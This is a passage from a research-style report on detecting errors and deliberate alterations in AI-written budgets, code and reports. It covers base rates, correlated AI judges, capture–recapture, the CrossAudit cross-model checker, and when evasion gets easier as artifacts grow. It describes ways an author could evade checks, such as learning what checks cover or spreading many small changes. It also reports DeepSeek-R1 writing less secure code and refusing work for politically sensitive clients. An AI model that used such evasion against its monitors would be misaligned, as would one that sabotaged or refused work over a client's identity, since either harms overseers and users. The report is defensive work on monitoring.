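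Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. It could then answer specific questions, such as whether the note mentions the patient's penicillin allergy, instead of the open question of whether anything is missing. One version of this method found 25 per cent of the notes that had a missing fact and wrongly flagged 2.7 per cent of sound notes. Another version, which did everything in a single prompt, found 37 per cent and wrongly flagged 6.2 per cent.

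Those rates are still low, but the more important missing facts were easier to find. *One note in three* (2026), a companion study, reports that the single prompt caught 59 per cent of the omissions graded as critical. This result is encouraging for a requester who cares mainly about large effects, although a medical fact with serious consequences may stand out more than an important contract term.

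People may have less trouble noticing omissions than language models do. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors reviewing notes caught omissions about as often as other errors. But in Panko's review of spreadsheet research, omissions were among the hardest errors for people to find. How well people notice omissions probably depends on how well they know what should be there.

Models had trouble with missing text in research papers too. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. The seven errors that no system caught were all deletions. The study did not count false alarms, so the system that caught 71 may simply have flagged more.

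To check a contract, the council could use the method that worked on medical notes. It would list the terms it asked for and have the model find the clause that contains each one. Any term without a clause is missing, so the council does not need to ask the model what is missing.

### Plausible changes and changes that nothing contradicts

A change is easier to notice if it looks out of place. When Gemini 3.0 Pro received papers one at a time or in small batches, it found 9 of 12 absurd phrases and 6 of 12 reversed claims. With so few examples the difference could be chance, and the model found only 6 of 12 spelling mistakes, which also look out of place. FINVERBENCH provides better evidence, because one model caught fewer of the altered company figures once Panda had rounded them like the rest.

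The documentation test gives the clearest view of how much a contradiction helps. Each planted error conflicted with something the models could look up, but some of the conflicts were much more direct than others:

| Planted error | Found, over nine runs |
|---|---:|
| Wrong time for a scheduled task | 27 of 27 |
| Wrong name for something | 25 of 27 |
| Reference to a file that does not exist | 43 of 54 |
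| Changed wording of a rule | 7 of 9 |
| Wrong number of items | 26 of 36 |
| Wrong description of what a program does | 6 of 18 |
| Wrong deadline | 3 of 9 |

Finding a reference to a missing file requires only a list of files, but checking a description of a program requires reading the program and working out what it does. The real out-of-date statements followed a similar pattern. At least one run found 30 of the 37 that conflicted with another current file, but only two of the five that conflicted solely with records of past changes. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends ordinary software for anything it can check, such as whether a stated number of items matches the number of files.

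A model can be very accurate when it has good evidence to compare against. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) describes a checker trained to compare a report with separate evidence from the X-ray image. It flagged 97.7 per cent of the inconsistent items, wrongly flagged 0.6 per cent of the consistent ones, and caught 97.4 per cent of the omissions. Systems given only one source were right half the time, because the researchers balanced the test so that neither source alone could reveal the answer.

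That checker had special training and was tested on 524 short items, so nobody should expect a general model to reach 97.7 per cent on a long budget. The council should expect the half-right result if it asks a model to judge the repair payment from the budget alone. If it also supplies the parks department's request, the model would have two short texts that directly contradict each other.

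## What a flag or a clean result shows

If a council's budget is flagged, the chance that it contains an alteration depends on the false-alarm rate and the *base rate* (the share of all budgets that contain an alteration) as well as the detection rate.

### Base rates

Suppose 1 budget in 1,000 contains an alteration, and a check flags 80 per cent of altered budgets and 10 per cent of sound ones. For 100,000 budgets, the results would be:

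| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Altered | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sound | 9,990 | 89,910 | 99,900 |
| Total | 10,070 | 89,930 | 100,000 |

Only 80 of the 10,070 flagged budgets (0.8 per cent) contain an alteration. Of the 89,930 that pass, 20 contain one, so a clean result lowers the chance of an alteration from 0.1 per cent to about 0.02 per cent. The chance is so low mostly because alterations were rare to begin with.

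The calculation is easier with odds. Before the check, the odds of an alteration are 1 to 999. A flag multiplies them by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, here 80 ÷ 10 = 8. A clean result multiplies them by 20 ÷ 90, or 0.22. The council can apply the same two multipliers to any base rate:

| Chance of an alteration before the check | After a flag | After a clean result |
|---:|---:|---:|
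| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 47% | 2.4% |

Reducing false alarms increases confidence in a flag far more than detecting more alterations does. In the first row, perfect detection would raise the chance that a flag is correct from 0.8 per cent to only 1 per cent, but cutting false alarms to 1 in 1,000 would raise it to 44 per cent. For clean results, the detection rate matters more.

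Nobody knows the base rate of alterations in AI-written work, and counting flags is a bad way to estimate it. The check in the example flags about 10 per cent of budgets, a hundred times the share that were actually altered. The flagged share equals the detection rate times the base rate, plus the false-alarm rate times the share of unaltered budgets. The council could subtract the false alarms it expects, but a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate would change the estimate a lot. If it believed that rate was 9.9 per cent instead of 10, it would conclude that 0.24 per cent of budgets were altered, more than double the true figure. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) analyses the same problem for online content that breaks a platform's rules.

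*Auditing the Judge* (2026) derives the share of faulty items among those that pass as the base rate × (1 − detection rate) ÷ (1 − share flagged), which here is 0.1 per cent × 0.2 ÷ 0.8993, or 0.022 per cent. A seller who advertises both a high detection rate and a low remaining risk for the same documents has therefore reported one result twice. A low remaining risk may also just mean that the documents were good to start with.

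### When several checks agree

If a second check with the same rates also flags the budget, and its mistakes are independent of the first check's, the odds of an alteration rise by another factor of eight, bringing its probability to 6 per cent. A third such flag raises it to 34 per cent, but AI checkers rarely make independent mistakes.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had nine language models label the same 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When every pair of models has the same correlation *r* between their errors, *k* models carry about as much information as *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) independent ones. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones.

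*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. The most accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. Using a different kind of AI judge may not help much either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a model built specifically to make such decisions.

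Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared errors on a small set of examples with known answers before relying on a panel's agreement. The council could do this with last year's budget, once its departments have confirmed every line.

### Planting changes to estimate what remains

Planting known errors also makes it possible to estimate how many other errors a check has missed. Mills proposed this for software in 1972, according to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001). Suppose the council plants 20 wrong amounts in a copy of the budget, and a reader who doesn't know about them finds 16 of them and 8 other errors. The reader has found 80 per cent of the planted errors. If the other errors were equally easy to find, there were 10 of them, and two remain.

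That condition usually fails. Briand and colleagues cite an argument from the 1980s that planted faults are much easier to find than natural ones, and recent evidence supports it. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) reports an experiment in which a language model flagged 90 of 92 programs with planted faults but only 33 of 110 with natural ones. If a checker finds 30 natural faults, the estimated total is 31 using the detection rate for planted faults, but 100 using the rate for natural ones. The two groups of programs came from different programming problems, which may explain part of the gap in detection rates.

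The planted changes should therefore be about as hard to notice as the alteration the council fears. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors of varying severity in scientific papers, and nearly every system detected more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones.

The prompt should not reveal how many changes there are. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), GPT-5.4's score for counting the errors rose from 0.58 to 0.99 when the prompt gave the true number. Its score for identifying the errors stayed at 0.20, so it apparently adjusted the length of its list to match that number.

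### Capture–recapture

Two independent reviewers can produce an estimate without any planted changes. Biologists use this method, called *capture–recapture*, to count animals. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004) dates the method's use in software inspection to 1992.

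Suppose one reviewer finds 20 faults, another finds 25, and 10 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the faults on the first list. If that reviewer also found half of all the faults, the total is 50. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap, here 20 × 25 ÷ 10. Together the reviewers found 20 + 25 − 10 = 35 different faults, so about 15 remain unfound.

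This method works only if the faults one reviewer finds are no easier than average for the other to find. Suppose the document has 30 more faults that neither reviewer could notice. Both lists and their overlap would be the same, so the estimate would still be 50, but the true total would be 80. Shared blind spots always lower the estimate, because reviewers who find the same easy faults have a large overlap and seem to have found nearly everything.

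El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, measured the effect by simulating reviews of a document with 30 faults. Each reviewer had a 72 per cent chance of finding an easy fault and an 8 per cent chance of finding a hard one:

| Easy faults | Hard faults | Typical error in the estimate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 | 0 | 3% too low |
| 20 | 10 | 30% too low |
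| 10 | 20 | 57% too low |

In the last row the formula typically gives a total of about 13 when there are 30.

Real reviews show the same bias. Briand and colleagues tested six versions of the method on NASA software professionals' reviews of documents whose faults the researchers already knew. None was accurate enough with fewer than four reviewers, and most estimates were too low. They recommend a version that allows for some faults being harder to find than others. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam also found underestimates and proposed a correction based on past reviews.

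Reviewers who specialise cause the opposite error. If one checks only for overpayments and the other only for missing lines, their lists hardly overlap and the estimate is far too high. The council can assign reviewers different questions or use their overlap for an estimate, but it shouldn't do both with the same two reviewers.

Capture–recapture can't directly show whether a lone alteration is present. If the budget has one wrong line and neither reviewer finds it, there are no finds to put into the formula. But the overlap in the ordinary errors they find indicates how good the reviewers are. In the example they found 35 of an estimated 50 faults, or 70 per cent, so they would miss a lone alteration at least 30 per cent of the time if it were no easier to notice than those errors.

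Reviewers could also estimate what share of the faults they had found. *The Application of Subjective Estimates of Effectiveness to Controlling Software Inspections* (El Emam, Laitenberger and Harbich, 1999) reports such estimates from 30 engineers at Bosch Telecom who had inspected some code. The resulting estimates of the total number of faults had a median error of zero. That is surprisingly good, but individual estimates could still have been far too high or too low, and Panko's students overestimated how well they had done on spreadsheets.

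*STADS* (2018) uses a method from Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking to estimate the chance that the next random test of a program will show a new kind of behaviour. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of tests. If 30 kinds have appeared once in a million tests, the chance is about 30 in a million. When no test has failed so far, this is also roughly the upper limit on the chance that the next test will expose a fault. That limit does not rule out a fault that affects one input in a billion.

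### CrossAudit and repeated readings

Dong's November 2026 study is the most detailed measurement of what repeated readings add. It examined CrossAudit, a system in which one company's model checks work by another company's model, and ordinary software checks whatever it can.

Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote short Python functions from written descriptions and a few visible tests. From the functions that passed the visible tests, Dong used 110 that failed a larger set of hidden tests and 150 that passed them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra read each function with its description and visible tests and decided whether to block it.

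One reading caught 10.7 per cent of the defective programs. Eight readings, where a single objection was enough for a flag, caught 30.0 per cent but also flagged 16.0 per cent of the correct programs. If each reading had the same 10.7 per cent chance of catching any defective program, eight readings would have caught 60 per cent. The actual figure was lower, evidently because some faults were hard for the model to catch at every reading. Detection was still rising at the eighth reading, which added 1.9 percentage points.

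Dong varied the model, the instructions and the rule for counting a flag. The last column is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. A flag multiplies the odds of a defect by this ratio.

| Check | Defective programs flagged | Correct programs flagged | Multiplier for a flag |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, one reading | 10.7% | About 4.5% | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, eight readings | 30.0% | 16.0% | 1.9 |
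| The same, told to look for what the visible tests miss | 60.9% | 36.7% | 1.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra, four readings | 32.7% | 10.7% | 3.1 |
| Three models, 20 readings in all | 48.2% | 36.0% | 1.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, eight readings | 3.6% | 3.3% | 1.1 |
| The same readings, counting minor objections | 59.1% | 34.0% | 1.7 |

Most of the gains in detection came with a similar rise in false alarms. The two rows for Claude Sonnet 4.6 use the same readings but differ in how serious an objection must be to count, and the model looks useless in one and fairly thorough in the other. Its eight readings hardly differed, so repeating the check added little. CrossAudit may have caused this by setting the model to vary its answers as little as possible.

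None of these multipliers is large. About 11 per cent of the programs that passed the visible tests were defective. At that base rate, a flag after eight readings by GPT-5.6 Terra raises the chance of a defect to 18 per cent, and a clean result lowers it only to 9 per cent.

A flag can also be right for the wrong reason. Dong kept the model's comments from one reading to check for this. In that reading, the model commented on nine of the 110 defective programs and described the actual failure in five to seven of those nine.

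### Vague specifications

Three models missed 57 of the 110 defective programs in all twenty of their readings. Two AI raters agreed that for 44 of the 57, the written description did not settle which answer the hidden test expected. For example, a task might be to find the most common word in a text, with no rule for ties. The checker then has no basis for objecting, and calling the program defective is partly a judgement about the test.

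To see whether clearer descriptions would help, Dong had a model add a rule to 32 of these. The checker explained the failure in all nine cases where the new rule did not contradict the hidden tests, and in none of the 23 where it did. The nine came from only five programming problems, so this is suggestive at best. Further readings by more models also flagged many of the vague cases, so vagueness does not make detection impossible.

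### Source checks and a model's reading

Dong then tested CrossAudit on small scientific reports. Each came with the program that produced its result, a log of the run and a results file. In 49 faulty reports, these records did not match. In another 25, which Dong calls fabrications, the same wrong figure appeared in the log, the results file and the report.

CrossAudit's source check, which traces every number in a report to the record it came from, flagged all 49 inconsistent reports. It flagged none of the 25 fabrications, because every number in them matched its record. The model flagged 23 of the 25, and its reasoning was sound in 21 of those cases. In one case it worked through the program's calculation by hand and got 1, where the report gave 1,000.

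Rerunning the program would also have exposed nearly all of these errors, and more reliably than a model's arithmetic. The model's reading is more useful where nobody can rerun anything.

For the data study, Dong prepared 280 tables of 120 rows and planted a fault in half of them. Software written from the tables' documentation flagged 92 of the 140 faulty tables and no clean ones. The model flagged 65 faulty tables and four clean ones. Together they flagged 112 of the faulty tables, or 80 per cent. The software was better at finding every kind of fault it had rules for, such as negative values in a column that can't be negative. The model flagged some faults that take a little knowledge to spot, including an average atomic radius of 1.6 picometres for three atoms whose radii differed by 135 picometres.

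These figures allow a test of capture–recapture, because the true number of faulty tables is known. The two checks overlapped on 92 + 65 − 112 = 45 tables, so the formula gives 92 × 65 ÷ 45, or about 133, close to the real 140. The close match is partly luck. Neither check caught any of the 20 tables in which some rows had the wrong results attached, which lowered the estimate. On the other tables, each check caught faults that the other missed, which raised the estimate and offset most of that error.

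### "Clean" items that were not clean

The model also flagged 12 of the 74 scientific reports that were supposed to be sound. A one-by-one check in Dong's project found that eight of these flags were correct. Some reports, for example, wrongly stated that the program had used the inputs in a particular file.

Excluding those eight reports cuts the false-alarm rate from 16 per cent to about 6. Since the model detected 92 per cent of the fabrications, the multiplier for a flag rises from about 6 to about 15. Mistakes in a few supposedly clean items can therefore make a good check look mediocre. The experts in the FIND study also found real inconsistencies that nobody had planted. In *Active-SWE* (2026), the benchmark's list of known bugs included under 10 per cent of the valid bugs that GPT-5.5 found.

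A task's description can also cause false alarms. When Dong gave GPT-5.6 Terra single steps of larger scientific programs but described the whole problem as the task, the model flagged 68.7 per cent of the correct steps, sometimes because one step did not solve the whole problem. Describing only the step reduced false alarms to 36.0 per cent, but detection also fell, from 87.7 to 72.8 per cent.

All of the artifacts were small. Claude designed, ran and wrote up the studies under Dong's direction, and AI raters judged the vague descriptions and the reasons for flags. The main detection rates are more reliable than those judgments because they depend on hidden tests and known faults.

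### Alteration or error

When a flag is correct, the council knows that the amount is wrong but not whether the error was deliberate. Accidental errors are common. In DELEGATE-52, the best models damaged a quarter of the documents' content without being asked to. Suppose budgets contain five accidental wrong amounts on average, and 1 budget in 1,000 contains an alteration. Before the council looks at other evidence, a wrong amount then has about a 1 in 5,000 chance of being the alteration.

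The $90,000 figure benefits the contractor, but this is weak evidence of a deliberate alteration because about half of all accidental payment errors would also be overpayments. If a deliberate alteration would always overpay, the benefit to the contractor only doubles the odds of one, to about 1 in 2,500. Anyone who searches for a beneficiary after finding an error will usually find one. The evidence is much stronger if the council named the contractor as a suspect beforehand, or if ten separate errors all favour the same firm. Even then, there may be an innocent explanation, such as one outdated price list that caused all ten errors.

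An error that repeats under some conditions and not others is better evidence, because a checker can test for it. The council could have the system prepare the repair line 50 times with the contractor's real name and 50 times with an invented one, leaving everything else unchanged. If the wrong amount appeared 20 times with the real name and once with the invented one, the difference would almost certainly be due to the name rather than chance. But this wouldn't show that anyone intended the effect, because a model can pick up an association from its training data without anyone planning it.

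### DeepSeek-R1 under different prompts

The security company CrowdStrike ran a large comparison of this kind on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes 50 programming tasks, each paired with 121 descriptions of the client that were irrelevant to the task, such as an industrial control system based in Tibet. Each model in the study received every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model.

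When the prompt contained no politically sensitive words, 19 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's programs had serious security flaws, compared with 27.2 per cent for the Tibetan control system. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. DeepSeek-R1 refused 45 per cent of the requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always fulfilled these requests.

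CrowdStrike describes the Tibetan result as an increase of almost 50 per cent, which is correct relative to the baseline, but the absolute rise is 8.2 percentage points. With 250 programs per description, that is 68 flawed programs, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. Among 121 descriptions, one gap of that size could be chance. The overall result is more convincing because several topics that the Chinese government treats as sensitive had the same effect.

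A language model also did the scoring. Its judgement of whether the code was vulnerable matched a person's on 91 per cent of 85 sampled programs. CrowdStrike does not state whether it hid the client's name from the scoring model. If the name was visible, the model's own associations might have influenced some scores.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code for these groups. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training the model to comply may have taught it to associate certain names with something bad, which could then have affected its code. CrowdStrike acknowledges that this is a guess. Either this unintended effect or deliberate sabotage would explain the pattern, and the comparison can't distinguish between them.

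It shows even less about any single program. At these rates, about 70 per cent of the flawed programs for the Tibetan client would have been expected even without the mention of Tibet, so someone in Tibet who received one flawed program from DeepSeek-R1 could not reasonably conclude that their location was the cause.

### Records of how the work was made

Records such as the instructions a model received, a file's change history and access logs can provide the most direct evidence of intent. If the council finds an instruction to favour the contractor, it would need little statistical evidence to show intent.

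Records are only as trustworthy as the people and systems that keep them, and whoever made an alteration may control both. Even a complete history may show who changed a line but not why. A model may still be at fault when no suspicious instruction is found, because the cause may lie in its training.

Some models also write out their reasoning before they answer. In the Falun Gong cases, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning sometimes included remarks that the group was "sensitive" and that helping might be against policy. The model then turned to the technical question, wrote a detailed plan for the program, and refused anyway. The reasoning shows that the model had processed the group's name, but the refusal did not follow from the plan. A model's written reasoning can therefore point investigators to a possible cause, but it doesn't prove that cause.

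False records that all agree can arise by accident, though they may look like a deliberate cover-up. In one of Dong's experiments, 384 readings examined the wrong program because of a mix-up over which one to load. Every automated check passed because each tested only whether the program was the same under all conditions.

The council should correct the $90,000 to $40,000 whether or not the error was intentional. Checking every other payment to the same contractor, and the same kind of payment in other budgets from the same system, would take little effort and would be worthwhile even if an alteration is unlikely. If those payments are also too high, and their source documents are correct, the council would have good reason to examine the system's instructions and the access logs.

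## Whether evasion gets easier as artifacts grow

If the council's next budget has 100,000 lines instead of 10,000, an altered line might seem much more likely to get through. The argument for this has five premises:

1. The amount of output grows faster than the time people have to review it.
2. A longer artifact offers more places for a change.
3. An able author can learn what the checks cover.
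4. Small changes can add up to a large one.
5. Checkers that resemble the author share its blind spots.

An author can know the checks or share a checker's blind spots even when the artifact is a one-page contract. Those two premises therefore support the conclusion only if longer artifacts make the problem worse.

### Output and review time

The best evidence that output is growing faster than review comes from open-source AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined pull requests (proposed code changes) from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183 per cent. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36 per cent of their earlier rate on changes with traces of AI use, and to 46 per cent on the rest.

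Multiplying these figures suggests that reviewers wrote about as many comments as before, or up to 30 per cent more, on nearly three times as much code. This calculation is rough because it combines a median with averages over all changes. But it fits the study's finding that about 80 per cent of changes without traces of AI use still had a human reviewer. Human review was much rarer for accounts that used automated tools to submit hundreds of changes a quarter. People reviewed about half of those changes in early 2024 and less than 30 per cent by 2026, or about 40 per cent in projects that were active throughout.

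Company data suggest the same trend but are harder to interpret. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites figures from the software company Faros AI on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98 per cent more pull requests, the average request was 154 per cent larger, and review time rose by 91 per cent. Review time could have risen because reviewers spent longer reading or only because requests waited longer.

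None of this evidence measures detection. A reviewer may write fewer comments because the code is better, and Bodkin and colleagues call the decline only suggestive of reduced attention. Human reading is also only one kind of review. Software can compare or add up 100,000 lines in seconds, and a proof checker can verify millions of lines of proof that nobody reads. The premise that evasion gets easier as artifacts grow is therefore well supported for human reading but wrong for automatic checks, so the concern is with the parts of an artifact that only a reader can judge.

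### More places for a change

When a budget grows from 10,000 lines to 100,000, the chance that a random 300-line sample includes a single altered line falls from 3 per cent to 0.3 per cent.

But a place is useful to someone making an alteration only if a change there has an effect, and the number of such places need not grow in proportion to length. Suppose the budget is longer only because it splits the same $500 million into smaller items, so that the average line falls from $50,000 to $5,000. If other checks would now catch any line overstated by more than $5,000, someone would have to alter at least ten lines to gain $50,000. To have a 95 per cent chance of drawing at least one of them, the council would have to sample about 25,900 lines. That is more than the 9,500 it needed for one altered line in the shorter budget, but only 26 per cent of the lines instead of 95 per cent.

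If the budget is longer because the council spends ten times as much, there may be ten times as many payments worth altering. Code bases probably fall somewhere in between, since a larger program usually does more things that matter, but much of it has no influence on who gets money or access. Nobody seems to have measured how the number of places where an alteration would do harm grows with length, so this premise rests on line counts rather than evidence about effects.

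### What an author can learn about the checks

A trial in the Indian state of Rajasthan gives strong evidence that people adapt to checks they can predict. Researchers randomly assigned police stations to run roadside breath tests either at one fixed location or in rotation among three. Rotating checkpoints reduced night-time accidents by 17 per cent and deaths by 25 per cent, while fixed ones had no significant effect (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2019, *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*).

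The fixed checkpoints were where local police chiefs expected to catch the most drunk drivers. J-PAL's summary, *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*, reports that more frequent checks made the unpredictable checkpoints more effective, but not the fixed ones. Frequent checks at fixed locations reduced the number of drunk drivers caught per night, probably because drivers learned sooner to take other roads.

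The trial is weaker evidence about AI systems because drivers passed the same checkpoints week after week, whereas a model that writes one budget may get no information about what the council checked. The model could still have learned auditors' usual methods from its training data. A system that writes thousands of budgets might also receive feedback on which ones users rejected.

Knowing about a check also doesn't help much if the check covers every line, or if the council draws a random sample after the budget is final.

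### The inspection game

Game theorists call this kind of conflict an *inspection game*. One side decides whether to break a rule, and the other decides whether to spend money on checking. Early work applied these games to arms control, and *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) also covers accounting, insurance and pollution.

Suppose a budget's author would gain $50,000 by altering a line and would pay a $1 million penalty if caught. Checking the line costs the council $5 and lets it recover the $50,000 if the line is wrong. Each cell below gives the author's result and then the council's, which counts only what the council spends and recovers by checking.

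| | Council checks the line | Council does not check |
|---|---:|---:|
| Author alters the line | −$950,000 / +$49,995 | +$50,000 / $0 |
| Author leaves it alone | $0 / −$5 | $0 / $0 |

If the council never checked, the author would alter the line. The council would then do better to check, which would make the author stop altering it. With no alterations to find, the checks would waste money, and the council would do better to stop checking.

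The only stable solution is for both sides to choose at random, with probabilities that leave the other side nothing to gain by changing its behaviour. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, give the general solution, which works out as follows for the council:

- **How often the council checks.** If it checks a share *y* of lines, altering one earns the author $50,000 − *y* × $1,000,000 on average. This is zero when *y* is 5 per cent, which is the gain divided by the penalty.
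- **How often the author alters a line.** If the author alters a share *x* of lines, checking one earns the council *x* × $50,000 − $5 on average. This is zero when *x* is 0.01 per cent, or one line in 10,000, which is the cost of a check divided by the amount recovered.

In this model, raising the penalty does not reduce the number of alterations. A $2 million penalty halves the share of lines the council checks, to 2.5 per cent, but the author still alters one line in 10,000. Halving the cost of a check, to $2.50, does halve the rate of alterations.

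The result about penalties depends on the model's assumptions. Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated finite populations in which people copy whoever is doing better, and found that high penalties did suppress crime. Penalties only slightly above the gain from crime also suppressed it, while those in between worked worst. When inspectors were extremely rare, penalties made no difference.

The council can also do better by committing in advance. If it credibly announces that it will check 6 per cent of lines at random, altering a line costs the author $10,000 on average, so a purely self-interested author will not do it. The council has to keep checking even when it finds nothing. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) reaches a similar result for an inspector with a fixed number of inspections to spread over many periods. The other side obeys the rules as long as some inspections remain.

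Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, applied inspection game theory to ticket checks on Munich's public transport. The share of passengers checked should equal the fare divided by the fine, and the real figures roughly agreed. The fines should also have covered the cost of the inspectors, but the city treasurer complained that they covered only about half. One of Avenhaus's explanations is that the checks were not truly random, because regular fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors in time.

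Greater length weakens deterrence in this game if the review budget stays the same. Checking 600 lines is enough to deter the author when the artifact has 10,000 lines, but at 100,000 lines it covers only 0.6 per cent of them, and altering a line earns the author $44,000 on average. To restore deterrence, the council would have to check more than 5,000 lines or raise the penalty above $8.3 million. If its checkers recognised only 60 per cent of the altered lines they examined, it would need to check more than 8,300 lines.

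All this assumes that the author has something to lose. If the council only corrects the amount, being caught just cancels the gain, and the author still profits on average unless the council checks every line. A contractor or software supplier can also lose business or face prosecution. It is much less clear whether an AI system would treat retraining or withdrawal from use as a loss, so the deterrence argument applies better to people than to models.

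### Repeated attempts

Someone who keeps making alterations also keeps risking exposure. If a check detects each one with probability *q*, and the results are independent, the chance of detecting at least one of *n* is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. With a detection rate of only 5 per cent:

| Alterations | Chance of detecting at least one |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

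One detection can lead to the rest, because it gives the council a reason to re-examine everything from the same source. But at this rate, 19 alterations would succeed on average before the first one failed, which at $50,000 each comes to $950,000. A weak check can therefore help against a long series of alterations, but it offers almost no protection against the first few.

The assumption of independence is again doubtful. Suppose a check catches 10 per cent of one kind of alteration and none of another, and the author is equally likely to favour either kind. The average detection rate is still 5 per cent. But if all 20 alterations are of the same kind, the chance of catching at least one falls from 64 per cent under independence to 44 per cent, because half the time the check can't detect any of them. If the alterations are either all caught or all missed, the chance is 5 per cent.

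False alarms accumulate in the same way. A check that wrongly flags 1 per cent of sound budgets has an 18 per cent chance of flagging at least one of 20 sound budgets.

### Many small changes

A series of changes can also be visible in a total even when each change is too small to see. Suppose repair bills differ from their estimates by random amounts with a standard deviation of $1,000, so about two-thirds are within $1,000 of the estimate. If someone then adds $200 to every bill, each addition is 0.2 standard deviations, far too little to notice.

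Over *k* bills, the additions total *k* × $200. The random differences partly cancel, so the standard deviation of their total grows only with the square root of *k*. After 100 bills, the additions total $20,000, while the standard deviation is √100 × $1,000, or $10,000. The shift is therefore two standard deviations, up from 0.2 for one bill. The last column shows how often a check that raises an alarm at two standard deviations would detect the shift. Such a check would raise false alarms about 2 per cent of the time.

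| Bills | Total added | Standard deviation of the total | Shift in standard deviations | Detection rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | $200 | $1,000 | 0.2 | 4% |
| 25 | $5,000 | $5,000 | 1 | 16% |
| 100 | $20,000 | $10,000 | 2 | 50% |
| 400 | $80,000 | $20,000 | 4 | 98% |

As an artifact grows to include more bills, the total loss gets easier to detect if someone takes a constant amount per bill, but harder if the total stays the same. For example, a loss of $20,000 is two standard deviations over 100 bills but only 0.2 over 10,000.

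The checker also has to add up the right bills. If one contractor's 100 bills are too high, the total for that contractor is far more informative than the total for the whole budget. The checker doesn't need to add up bills at all if the council can match each one to an exact source record.

### Nuclear material accounting

Nuclear inspectors have worked with these statistics for decades. The IAEA's safeguards glossary distinguishes *abrupt diversion*, the removal of a large amount of nuclear material at once, from *protracted diversion*, a series of small removals that add up to a large amount. The amount of concern for plutonium is 8 kilograms, roughly what a country might need for one bomb.

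The main measure is *material unaccounted for*, which is the opening stock plus everything added, minus everything removed and the closing stock. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 7,500, ships 7,480 and ends with 512. The material unaccounted for is 500 + 7,500 − 7,480 − 512 = 8 kilograms.

No measurement at such a plant is exact. According to Burr, Bonner and colleagues, in *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, the system raises an alarm if the difference exceeds two to three standard deviations. For plants that separate plutonium from used fuel, the IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1 per cent, or 75 kilograms here. The missing 8 kilograms are therefore about a tenth of a standard deviation. Even if the errors were independent from year to year, the plant would have to lose 8 kilograms every year for about 350 years before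 the total reached two standard deviations.

Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, cites a 1990 estimate by Marvin Miller of MIT for a plant of about this size at Rokkasho in Japan. With annual stocktaking, inspectors could reliably detect only losses above 246 kilograms, more than 30 times the amount of concern. At a plant that handled 400 kilograms a year, a standard deviation of 1 per cent would be 4 kilograms, so a loss of 8 kilograms would be detectable at two standard deviations.

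A fixed loss of plutonium is harder to detect in a larger plant because the measurement error grows with the plant. Most budgets, contracts and programs don't have this problem. The IAEA makes an exception for material in separate, countable items, where the difference between the records and the count should be zero and anything else indicates a problem. A clause or an approved payment is like a countable item. Growth makes changes harder to detect mainly in estimates, such as forecasts and expected repair costs.

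### Errors that do not cancel

The square-root calculation fails if the errors are all in the same direction. A scale that always reads slightly high produces a *systematic error*, whose total grows with the number of measurements exactly as a diversion does. Burr and colleagues therefore model random errors separately from errors that all measurements in an inspection period share, such as those from recalibrating the instrument.

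The repair bills could have the same problem if all the council's estimates came from one outdated price list. Suppose that shared error has a standard deviation of $200 per bill, on top of the random $1,000. After 100 bills, the extra $20,000 is only 0.9 standard deviations instead of two, and adding more bills never raises that figure above one.

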